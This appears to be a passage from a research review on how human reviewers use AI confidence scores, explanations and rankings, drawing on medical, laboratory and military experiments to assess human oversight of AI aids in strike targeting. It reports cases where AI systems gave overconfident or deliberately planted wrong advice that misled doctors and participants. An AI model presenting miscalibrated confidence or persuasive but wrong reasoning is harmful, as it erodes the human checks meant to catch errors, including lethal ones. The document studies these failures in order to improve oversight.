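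AI output may also change how sure people are without changing what they decide. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents who saw an AI's output after their own reading changed their grade in 9.7% of readings but their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. Some of these changes may have come from reading the image twice, since no group reread the images without AI. A rise in confidence could matter for a strike even if the identification stays the same, because it could raise a reviewer's confidence from 90% to above a 95% threshold.

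### One probability or all of them

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues compared several ways of displaying the same network's output. The 302 participants, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, chose among seven diagnoses for a photograph of a skin lesion, first alone and then with the AI's help. Showing the probability of all seven diagnoses raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing only the probability that the lesion was malignant didn't raise accuracy, and neither did showing similar images with known diagnoses.

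The single figure didn't suit the task, because three of the seven diagnoses were malignant and an 84% chance of malignancy doesn't help a doctor choose among them. Tschandl and Rinner suggest that a single figure might be enough for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. A strike is also a yes-or-no decision, but the reviewer has to identify the object first, and a single score for "launcher" doesn't show what else the object might be.

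Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and looked at fewer of the images as the test went on. A reviewer with ninety seconds would probably stop looking at them too.

Participants who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch if it gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. This is sensible only if the AI's probabilities are good. In a further test with 155 participants, the researchers altered the output so that the highest probability went to a random wrong diagnosis. The AI's help had produced a median gain of 9.5 points, but the altered output led to a loss of 6.3 points, and participants at every level of experience were vulnerable.

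A ranked list may be less useful than a set of probabilities. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases with images. Some had no help, while others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses in order with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was only 2.5 points higher with the list than with no help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

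When the top entry on the list was wrong, the radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. When shown a single diagnosis, they followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists faced different mistakes in the two conditions. The list's top entry was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and the single diagnosis in five. Still, a list of alternatives is supposed to keep people from settling on one answer too early, and this one apparently didn't. Perhaps the radiologists assumed the AI had already considered the alternatives and ruled them out. The list also had no numbers, so they couldn't see how far ahead the top entry was.

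### Why explanations did not protect readers

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether hospital clinicians diagnosing the causes of acute breathing problems could spot an AI's bad reasons when shown how it reached its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports that systematically biased advice made the clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points without explanations and about 9 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the biased models diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, whatever their X-rays showed.

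The explanations in that study were heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. A heat map can show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but the clinician has to notice this and conclude that the diagnosis is unsound. A clinician who expects the AI to be right may instead look wherever the map is coloured and find something there.

In the chest X-ray experiment, 220 physicians saw AI advice explained either by boxes around the suspicious areas or by a typical image of the suggested disease next to the patient's. When the advice was right, physicians made 92.8% of diagnoses correctly with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was wrong, they did badly with both (23.6% and 26.1%). Boxes also made physicians agree with the AI sooner, whether or not it was right. Maven's yellow boxes look similar, and they might likewise make reviewers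 agree with the AI sooner without helping them judge when it is right.

Language models can support an answer with text and sources, which gives doctors more to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that cites medical literature when it answers questions about skin disease. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. After giving an answer, they saw the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

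Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the assistant's correct one 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. They were right to consider the sources, because the assistant was correct on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians found a supporting source and 66% of the others. But when the assistant was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the assistant, compared with 2 of 25 where none did.

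The numbers are small, and the experimenters did not control which sources seemed supportive. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources generously, even though they were told to rate the sources separately. Still, a source that seems supportive could plausibly mislead someone reviewing a target too. If a language model's summary links to an intercepted call that mentions a delivery to the right street, the reviewer may feel that the claim has been verified, even if the call, though genuine, gives no information about who is in the house.

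Step-by-step reasoning has a better record overall, but it hasn't helped doctors reject wrong advice. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. But they followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw no reasoning. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, showing the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise found that biased output markedly reduced what physicians gained from a language model, and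 that adding the model's reasoning didn't fix this.

All these explanations support the model's answer, even when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues tried explaining the model's uncertainty instead, by dividing an uncertainty score among its inputs. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, and about half of its uncertainty came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said that a yes or no was not enough and that doctors would need to know how much he smoked. For a strike, such an explanation might trace the uncertainty to a half-hidden number plate, which another drone pass could capture in full.

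In the test with five experts, these explanations raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong predictions that had a high uncertainty score. For wrong predictions with a low uncertainty score, the results were mixed. In four responses, the explanation made an expert more confident in a wrong answer because it matched the expert's own doubts.

### When doctors ignored good advice

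Doctors also fail to use AI advice that would help them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI alone was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

The radiologists made two mistakes in combining the AI's probability with their own reading. They gave the AI's figure too little weight, so they stayed too close to their own view when the two differed. They also treated the two readings as independent, although both came from the same image, which would make them too sure when the readings matched. One person can make both errors, so telling reviewers to trust the aid more, or less, would worsen one of the errors.

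Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless somebody can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help. An armed force that requires human judgment can't leave decisions about strikes to the AI alone, but it could withhold uncertain scores from reviewers, or at least test whether reviewers do better without those scores.

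In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice, but they also had to write their own questions to the model and may have done it badly.

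*AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But they didn't clearly outperform the AI working alone. That comparison is the one that matters for targeting, because if reviewers using an aid are no more accurate than the aid alone, their review isn't reducing errors overall, even if every reviewer is conscientious.

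Doctors sometimes have good reason not to follow the AI. In the skin-cancer experiment, experts who were unsure of their diagnosis gained 13.4 points from the AI's help, while those who were sure gained nothing. The researchers inferred confidence from how fast people answered, which is a rough measure. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they were sure of it.

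Efforts to win doctors' trust may reduce their distrust of correct AI outputs much more than their trust in wrong ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an "agentic" AI, which carries out a task in several steps, with an ordinary reasoning model. Physicians distrusted 52.9% of the reasoning model's correct outputs but only 4.6% of the agentic system's. They trusted 27.4% of the reasoning model's wrong outputs and 23.9% of the agentic system's. The physicians were rating outputs, and might have acted differently when treating a patient.

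*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing within expected bounds. Reviewers of lethal choices may likewise abandon a well-calibrated aid after its first visible error if they don't expect it to be wrong sometimes.

### Letting the score decide who looks

Swedish breast-screening clinics have tested using an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard or to screening with AI, where software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one read the rest.

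With AI, the number of readings fell by 44%, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system. The final results, published in early 2026, cover cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion that AI screening be no worse than standard screening. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

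Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores, and for the riskier images they saw marks on suspicious areas. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of how readers were allocated from the benefit of the display. But the result is far stronger evidence than anything from the laboratory, because the trial measured missed cancers in real patients.

For this purpose, a score's discrimination matters more than its calibration. It doesn't matter much whether a score of 10 means a 5% or a 10% risk of cancer, as long as most of the cancers get a 10.

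A targeting cell might have an average of 72 seconds per decision. If a score could pick out the 100 of every 1,000 proposals that most needed scrutiny, reviewers could spend about six and a half minutes on each of them by spending 36 seconds on each of the other 900.

The difficulty is choosing the 100. Breast screening gives a second reader to cases with high scores. The obvious scheme for targeting does the reverse, with long reviews for doubtful targets and short ones for targets at 0.97. Under that scheme, a wrong target would get only 36 seconds of review if a good decoy or an out-of-date database gave it a very high score. Reviewers may also be less attentive during those seconds, since the radiologists spent less time looking at cancers after a false all-clear.

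A better rule would give the longest reviews to the targets with the highest expected loss from approval, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a mistake would do 1,000 units of harm in a crowded street and 190 on an empty road. A target scored 0.97 in the street has an expected loss of 30, and a target scored 0.90 on the road has an expected loss of 19. The target in the street should get the longer review despite its higher score. This rule requires scores that are calibrated, including in crowded streets.

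### An aid that worked somewhere else

An aid needs to be tested where people will use it, because it may perform worse there than its developer reported. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, built a widely used model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

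The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at its alert threshold, even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Recalibration could not have restored its lost ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

The skin-cancer network named the right diagnosis for 76.2% of standard test images but only 53.9% of photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. The reason for this drop was easier to see, since the photographs included poor-quality images and kinds of lesion missing from the network's training data. Even so, the network flagged 95.2% of the patients who had skin cancer, along with about 40% of those who didn't. It was unreliable for naming diseases in these photographs, but it might still have helped decide which patients a doctor should see first.

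A local test has to cover the aid's specific task as well as the place where it will be used. An aid that finds vehicles well in a new theatre may still be bad at identifying which are launchers. A hospital can test a sepsis model on its old records before anyone relies on it, because the records show which patients had sepsis. An armed force entering a new theatre has few such records. It could stage tests with its own vehicles in similar terrain, but that wouldn't work for an aid that scores people.

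### Outcomes and second looks

Strike reviewers often cannot order further tests or find out later whether they were right, as doctors ordinarily can. The MASAI researchers could safely reduce the number of readings because they could count the cancers that appeared afterwards. An armed force that gave high-scoring targets a shorter review would have no comparable count of the civilians it had mistaken for fighters.

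The experiments with wrong advice mostly removed these protections. The doctors worked from fixed files and could not examine a patient or call a laboratory, so their situation was closer to a reviewer's than normal medical practice is. But they usually had more time than a reviewer. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the planted errors still lowered their scores considerably. People deciding whether to kill someone might be more careful than doctors whose mistakes could not harm a patient, but greater care may not help much if they have only ninety seconds and no other evidence to check.

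In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. A strike reviewer may also come to trust an aid after ten uneventful approvals, even if nobody has checked whether those targets were valid.

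## Laboratory experiments on how AI confidence is shown

Most laboratory research on confidence displays tests members of the public, who earn a few dollars online for predicting a stranger's income or deciding whether two photographs show the same face. Their mistakes harm nobody. But the experiments are cheap, so researchers can recruit hundreds of people, assign the displays at random and change one feature at a time.

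### Showing a score or leaving it out

Showing people an AI's confidence score seems to help them decide which advice to take. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people worked first with an AI's suggestions alone and then with one extra feature. When that feature was the AI's confidence, they followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence changed little.

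Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested whether a good score also makes the final decision more accurate. The study was from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas. In its first experiment, 445 people read short descriptions of individuals and chose between two answers about each, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a picture of how certain it was. Each person judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

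Most of the improvement in accuracy came from showing people the AI's prediction. Adding its uncertainty raised accuracy slightly more, though the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the uncertainty were also better at judging when they were right, and they took no longer to answer. But the AI, which was right in 76% to 88% of cases depending on the task, was still more accurate than nearly everyone. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw its uncertainty did better than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions.

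The scores in this experiment were probably much better than a real aid's. The researchers ran the AI on 100 slightly altered copies of each case to see how much its probability varied. They then used the true answers to make sure this measure of uncertainty was reliable before showing it to anyone. Without those answers, they write, the method would be "reckless and naive". An armed force that knew the true answers wouldn't need a reviewer, so the experiment shows what people can do with better scores than they are likely to get.

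In an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), confidence scores helped people trust an AI at the right times but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. The participants had no information that the AI lacked, so when they distrusted a prediction, they may have had nothing better to replace it with. A strike reviewer who sees a low score is in the same position unless there is another source to consult.

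People sometimes follow an AI less when it is more confident. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true, with help from a fictitious AI lie detector. The more confident the AI was, the more often people rejected its verdict, especially when it called someone a liar. The researchers suggest that people assume honesty by default and see accusations as socially risky. If so, some reviewers may resist a high score that labels a man a fighter, though soldiers in a war zone may well start from suspicion instead.

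Two features of the design weaken this finding. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. Participants also answered with a slider, and someone who always gives a moderate answer will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one.

### Scores that are too high or too low

People can learn to correct for a biased confidence score if they keep finding out whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. Participants only judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the score was the only clue.

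One group saw overconfident scores and had to learn that the AI was usually wrong when its score was below about 0.75. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten, about the same as for people who saw unbiased scores (86%). People corrected for underconfident scores equally well.

A fourth group saw reversed scores, so that the AI was right more often when its confidence was low. This group reached only 69%, and 44% of its members were still doing little better than chance near the end, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Reversed scores could occur in war if an enemy builds decoys that look more like textbook launchers than real launchers do.

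Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that a person gives the AI of being right, then

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its score. After each answer, both change in proportion to how much the outcome surprised the person. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. At those values, a person treats a score of 0.50 as a 65% chance and a score of 0.94 as about a 92% chance. At the start, then, people took high scores almost at face value and read low ones as higher than stated. In the group with overconfident scores, b had fallen to −1.9 by the end.

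The conditions were nearly ideal for learning, since an observer who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Reviewers of strikes rarely get one clear answer, let alone 50 in a row.

Most people do not notice a biased confidence score when they make ordinary decisions with it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph came from. After a first guess, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their guess. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed between groups.

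| AI's average confidence | Participants who noticed the bias | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | no bias to notice | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

People therefore lost about 40% of the benefit they could have had from the AI when its confidence was biased by ten points in either direction. Most of them thought its confidence was about right.

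In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and showed them during practice whether each answer was correct. About three-quarters of the participants now recognised the bias, but their results were not significantly better. Those with the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. They trusted both its answers and its confidence scores less, although its answers were as good as before.

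An armed force that knows its decision aid is overconfident should therefore correct the confidence scores before a reviewer sees them. If it instead adds a label such as "this system tends to be overconfident", each reviewer has to guess how much to subtract.

### Ranges and sets of answers

Some displays show a range instead of a single figure. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave hospital staff forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need, with ranges meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time. Although the staff planned shifts for a living and were familiar with this kind of forecast, they frequently misread the ranges, and seeing them made the staff less confident in their decisions.

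In their second experiment, Marusich and colleagues compared a single estimate of the AI's certainty with a range of estimates, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as a set of dots. The 600 participants did equally well with all four displays. But they had to answer at once, and a range is most useful for deciding whether to look again. An experiment that let people wait for more evidence might have found a difference.

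Frequencies may be easier to understand than ranges. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin-cancer screening experiment in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. A targeting screen using frequencies would show "94 of 100 proposals like this one were right" instead of "0.94".

A display can also list every answer that is still plausible. Conformal prediction is a method of building such lists so that they contain the true answer at a guaranteed rate, which the user chooses. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a medical system that lists diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level. In a common version of the method, engineers who want a vehicle detector's lists to be right 90% of the time would take these steps:

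1. Collect 99 labelled images that the detector has not trained on.
2. For each image, subtract the probability that the detector gave to the true class from 1. If it gave a real launcher 0.70, the result is 0.30.
3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new image, list every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

An image with probabilities of 0.62 for launcher, 0.25 for truck and 0.13 for bus would get the list "launcher, truck", while one with 0.94 for launcher would get only "launcher". The guarantee holds even if the detector's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a worse detector produces longer lists. But the new images must come from the same kind of source as the 99, so decoys or a new theatre can break the guarantee.

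The guarantee is also an average over all images, and a reviewer could easily mistake it for a guarantee about each list. Suppose 60 of 100 lists name a single class and 50 of those are right, while the other 40 name two classes and always include the true one. The lists are right 90% of the time overall, but the single-class lists are right only 83% of the time. A reviewer would probably assume that the shortest lists are the most reliable.

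The 90% target can also hide failures on rare objects. If 2% of the vehicles in a valley are launchers, a detector could leave every launcher off its lists and still meet the target. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) tests ways to improve the worst classes' results, and finds one that only slightly reduces accuracy for the best classes.

How much a list helps depends on how well the reader can pick the right answer from it. The same paper compares a simulated expert, who recognises the right answer whenever the list includes it, with a simulated guesser, who picks from the list at random. With three-answer lists that include the right answer 90% of the time, the expert would score 90% and the guesser 30%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which such lists were useful to human decision-makers, but adds that the methods have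 had less practical impact than their technical progress might suggest.

### An aid that abstains

Designers can also make an aid abstain, so that it submits only cases above a certain score. Suppose an aid finds 200 possible launchers and gives 100 of them a calibrated score of 0.95, 60 a score of 0.80 and 40 a score of 0.60. If it submits them all, the reviewer should expect 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 wrong proposals, compared with five if it submits only those scored 0.95. But the 100 cases it then withholds include about 72 real launchers, so somebody has to examine those cases in another way or accept missing the launchers among them.

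Having the AI abstain when it is uncertain is consistent with the finding that an AI's probabilities made radiologists' diagnoses worse when the AI was uncertain. But abstention does not protect against a wrong target that the AI scores highly, which may be the most dangerous kind of error.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined a related rule, under which the AI's answer stands automatically whenever its top probability is far enough ahead of the second, and the person's answer counts in all other cases. They gave 100 people visual puzzles, most of them with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. The 20 people who saw the AI's probability for every possible answer were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers then calculated that accuracy under the rule would have been 69.5%.

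The rule was more accurate overall because people had rejected many of the AI's correct answers. But it would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors, 31.2% compared with 37.5% for the people. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy would choose the rule and get more of the errors that a reviewer is there to stop.

If an aid doesn't abstain, its users can switch it off. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* could mute an AI teammate that kept giving wrong answers in the part of the game where it answered by itself. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting it than they would have by leaving it on. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they would have with perfect foresight, often after the AI had already lost the team points. The teams knew the AI was doing badly because they heard the right answer after each question.

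### Judging before the advice appears

Another way to protect a reviewer's judgment is to ask for it before showing the aid's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), using a task similar to identifying a wanted man. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

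In one experiment, 86 people first decided alone. The AI's verdict appeared only if it contradicted them, and they could then change their answer. They were right 93.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from their accuracy when they saw the verdict from the start.

But more of the AI's mistakes went uncorrected when people judged first. They gave in to a wrong verdict in 12% of the cases where the AI was mistaken. In another 26%, they had already made the same mistake themselves, so no warning appeared and nobody looked again. The total was 38%, compared with about 28% when people saw the verdict from the start.

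A targeting cell that flagged only disagreements would also miss errors that the reviewer and the aid share. Telling reviewers that the aid agrees with them might only make them harder to correct, as it did with the quiz teams. Some cases where the reviewer and the aid agree therefore need a second check by someone with a different source of information.

Kokje and colleagues also tried giving help only on request. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's verdict, and did so for 27% of the pairs of faces. When they asked, they tended to follow the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. In another, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a percentage showing how similar the faces were. These percentages didn't help, and people did better overall in the experiment without them. The AI counted anything above 60% as a match, so people may have read 65% as doubt about a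 match when it only measured resemblance.

Interest in "cognitive forcing" designs grew after Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. These designs make people give their own answer first, for example, or wait before they see the AI's. They reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice, and they helped most among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

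These designs had considerable drawbacks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they also made people rely less on correct advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that participants often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Officers clearing a long list of targets would have good reason to ask for such a step to be removed, or to click through it.

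Forcing people to think doesn't always work, even when they tolerate it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. The same paper reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. This suggests that designers should concentrate on making errors easier to find, since a delay gives reviewers more time but may not give them anything to check.

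### Combining two judgments

A reviewer who judges first ends up with two estimates, their own and the aid's, and has to combine them. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studied how people do this. They asked 89 people to estimate how much of a display was orange and how much was blue, showed them a machine's estimate, and let them revise their own. If A is the first estimate, R the machine's and B the revised one, the weight that a person gives to the advice is

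(B − A) / (R − A).

The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 1 for someone who adopts it, and 0.5 for someone who goes halfway. The most common behaviour was to take an average of the two estimates, however far apart they were. Some participants instead trusted the machine less, or doubted themselves more, when its estimate was far from theirs.

These participants were estimating a quantity, so the experiment doesn't prove that reviewers would average probabilities in the same way. If they did, they could approve targets when the evidence weighs against them. Suppose launchers and trucks are equally common, and an aid gives a vehicle a calibrated score of 0.94 for being a launcher. The reviewer has independent evidence that, taken alone, would leave only a 2% chance of a launcher. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 24%. Averaging them gives 48%, or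 roughly even odds.

The reviewer's own estimate may also stop being independent over time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80%. On their own, participants were right about 64% of the time. During the second round, their confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, even though they gave each answer and confidence rating before seeing the AI's.

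Participants' confidence shifted moderately toward the AI's, and the shift lasted into the third round, when the AI was no longer present. It happened whether the AI gave advice, acted as an equal partner or made the decision while the person watched. Participants who were told after each question whether they had been right shifted less, and by the third round their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Requiring reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's score therefore keeps the current score from influencing that judgment, but does not remove the effect of earlier scores.

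People use their own confidence to decide when to take advice. In a small experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the odds that a person would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% with each extra point of the person's own confidence on a five-point scale.

A more thorough solution, proposed in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), is to have a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases.

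The most important result for targeting is that the method was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Its average accuracy was higher because the AI was right 77% of the time. Out of 100 proposals, the method would let through about eight correct ones that an advised person would have rejected, and about three more wrong ones. If these rates held for strikes, the method would be worse than ordinary advice whenever a wrongful strike is more than about three times as bad as a missed target.

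The same data suggest a stricter rule: strike only if a person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict reaches the same one. People working alone were about 5 points more accurate than people with the AI's advice when the AI was wrong, and 5 to 6 points less accurate when it was right. Out of 100 proposals, the strict rule would stop roughly one more wrong strike than ordinary advice and lose about four more valid targets, which is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as losing a valid target. But a targeting cell would have to mix the proposed targets with objects the aid had not flagged, to keep the reviewer from knowing the verdict.

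### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Designers can get a confidence figure from a language model in several ways, the first of which is to use token probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the question allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as a score. In free text, the probability applies to the wording rather than the claim, so a model might give 0.5 to "launcher" and 0.4 to "missile truck" when both mean the same thing. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the last step may have a probability close to 1 just because it follows from what the model has already written.

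Designers can instead ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers "launcher" 17 times out of 20, the score is 0.85. This avoids problems with differences in wording, but it measures the model's consistency, so a model that relies on an outdated map may score 1.0 by giving the same wrong answer 20 times.

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to prompt it for one. The model generates this figure the same way it generates other text, and the figure may or may not be calibrated.

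Further training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's token probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated after initial training but clearly less so after the later training that made it a better assistant. Models have become far more accurate since then, but a buyer still needs calibration results for the exact model version and the method that produces its confidence score.

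The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* shows what can happen without such tests. Its 16 AI systems used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a team of experienced players disagreed with an AI, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI said carbon with 93% confidence, and the other said nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87%. Different people had built the two systems, so their percentages were not necessarily comparable. Decision aids from different coalition partners could easily have the same problem.

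If a model states its confidence in phrases such as "likely", designers can test those too by checking how often statements with each phrase prove true.

### Length, fluency and checkable reasons

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers but didn't improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a fact-checking study in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, regardless of the type of explanation it gave.

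Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave 27 people visual puzzles and recorded their answers before any help, after the AI's answer, and after an explanation, which was either a language model's text or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

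People can also be convinced by features other than those that indicate a reliable answer. In the quiz tournament, coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were signs that an AI was right, but players trusted explanations more when they contained quotations or superficially resembled the question. But explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

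Explanations can help much more when people can check them. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its probabilities scored 47%. Those who saw its written explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone, and corrected 47.5% of its errors. With the visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16% of its errors.

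Each group had only 20 people, and the visual puzzles used different AI models for different displays, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But the contrast makes sense, because someone reading a flawed argument about a logic question has everything needed to find the flaw, while someone told that a shape "is consistent with a launcher under camouflage netting" can only look at the same blurred shape again. A language model's summary of a target is more like the logic question if it gives the time and place of each observation and links to the original, so that the reviewer can check whether the photograph is from this week. Even in the logic experiment, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

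## Experiments with soldiers and simulated targets

Some experiments test people's decisions about whom to shoot, and a few use soldiers or cadets. Because the targets are simulated, researchers know which are hostile and can count mistakes. Armed forces can rarely do this after a real strike.

### Identification aids on a rifle

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian military research, describes an aid that helps infantry avoid shooting their own side. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies a friend, but if there is no reply, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

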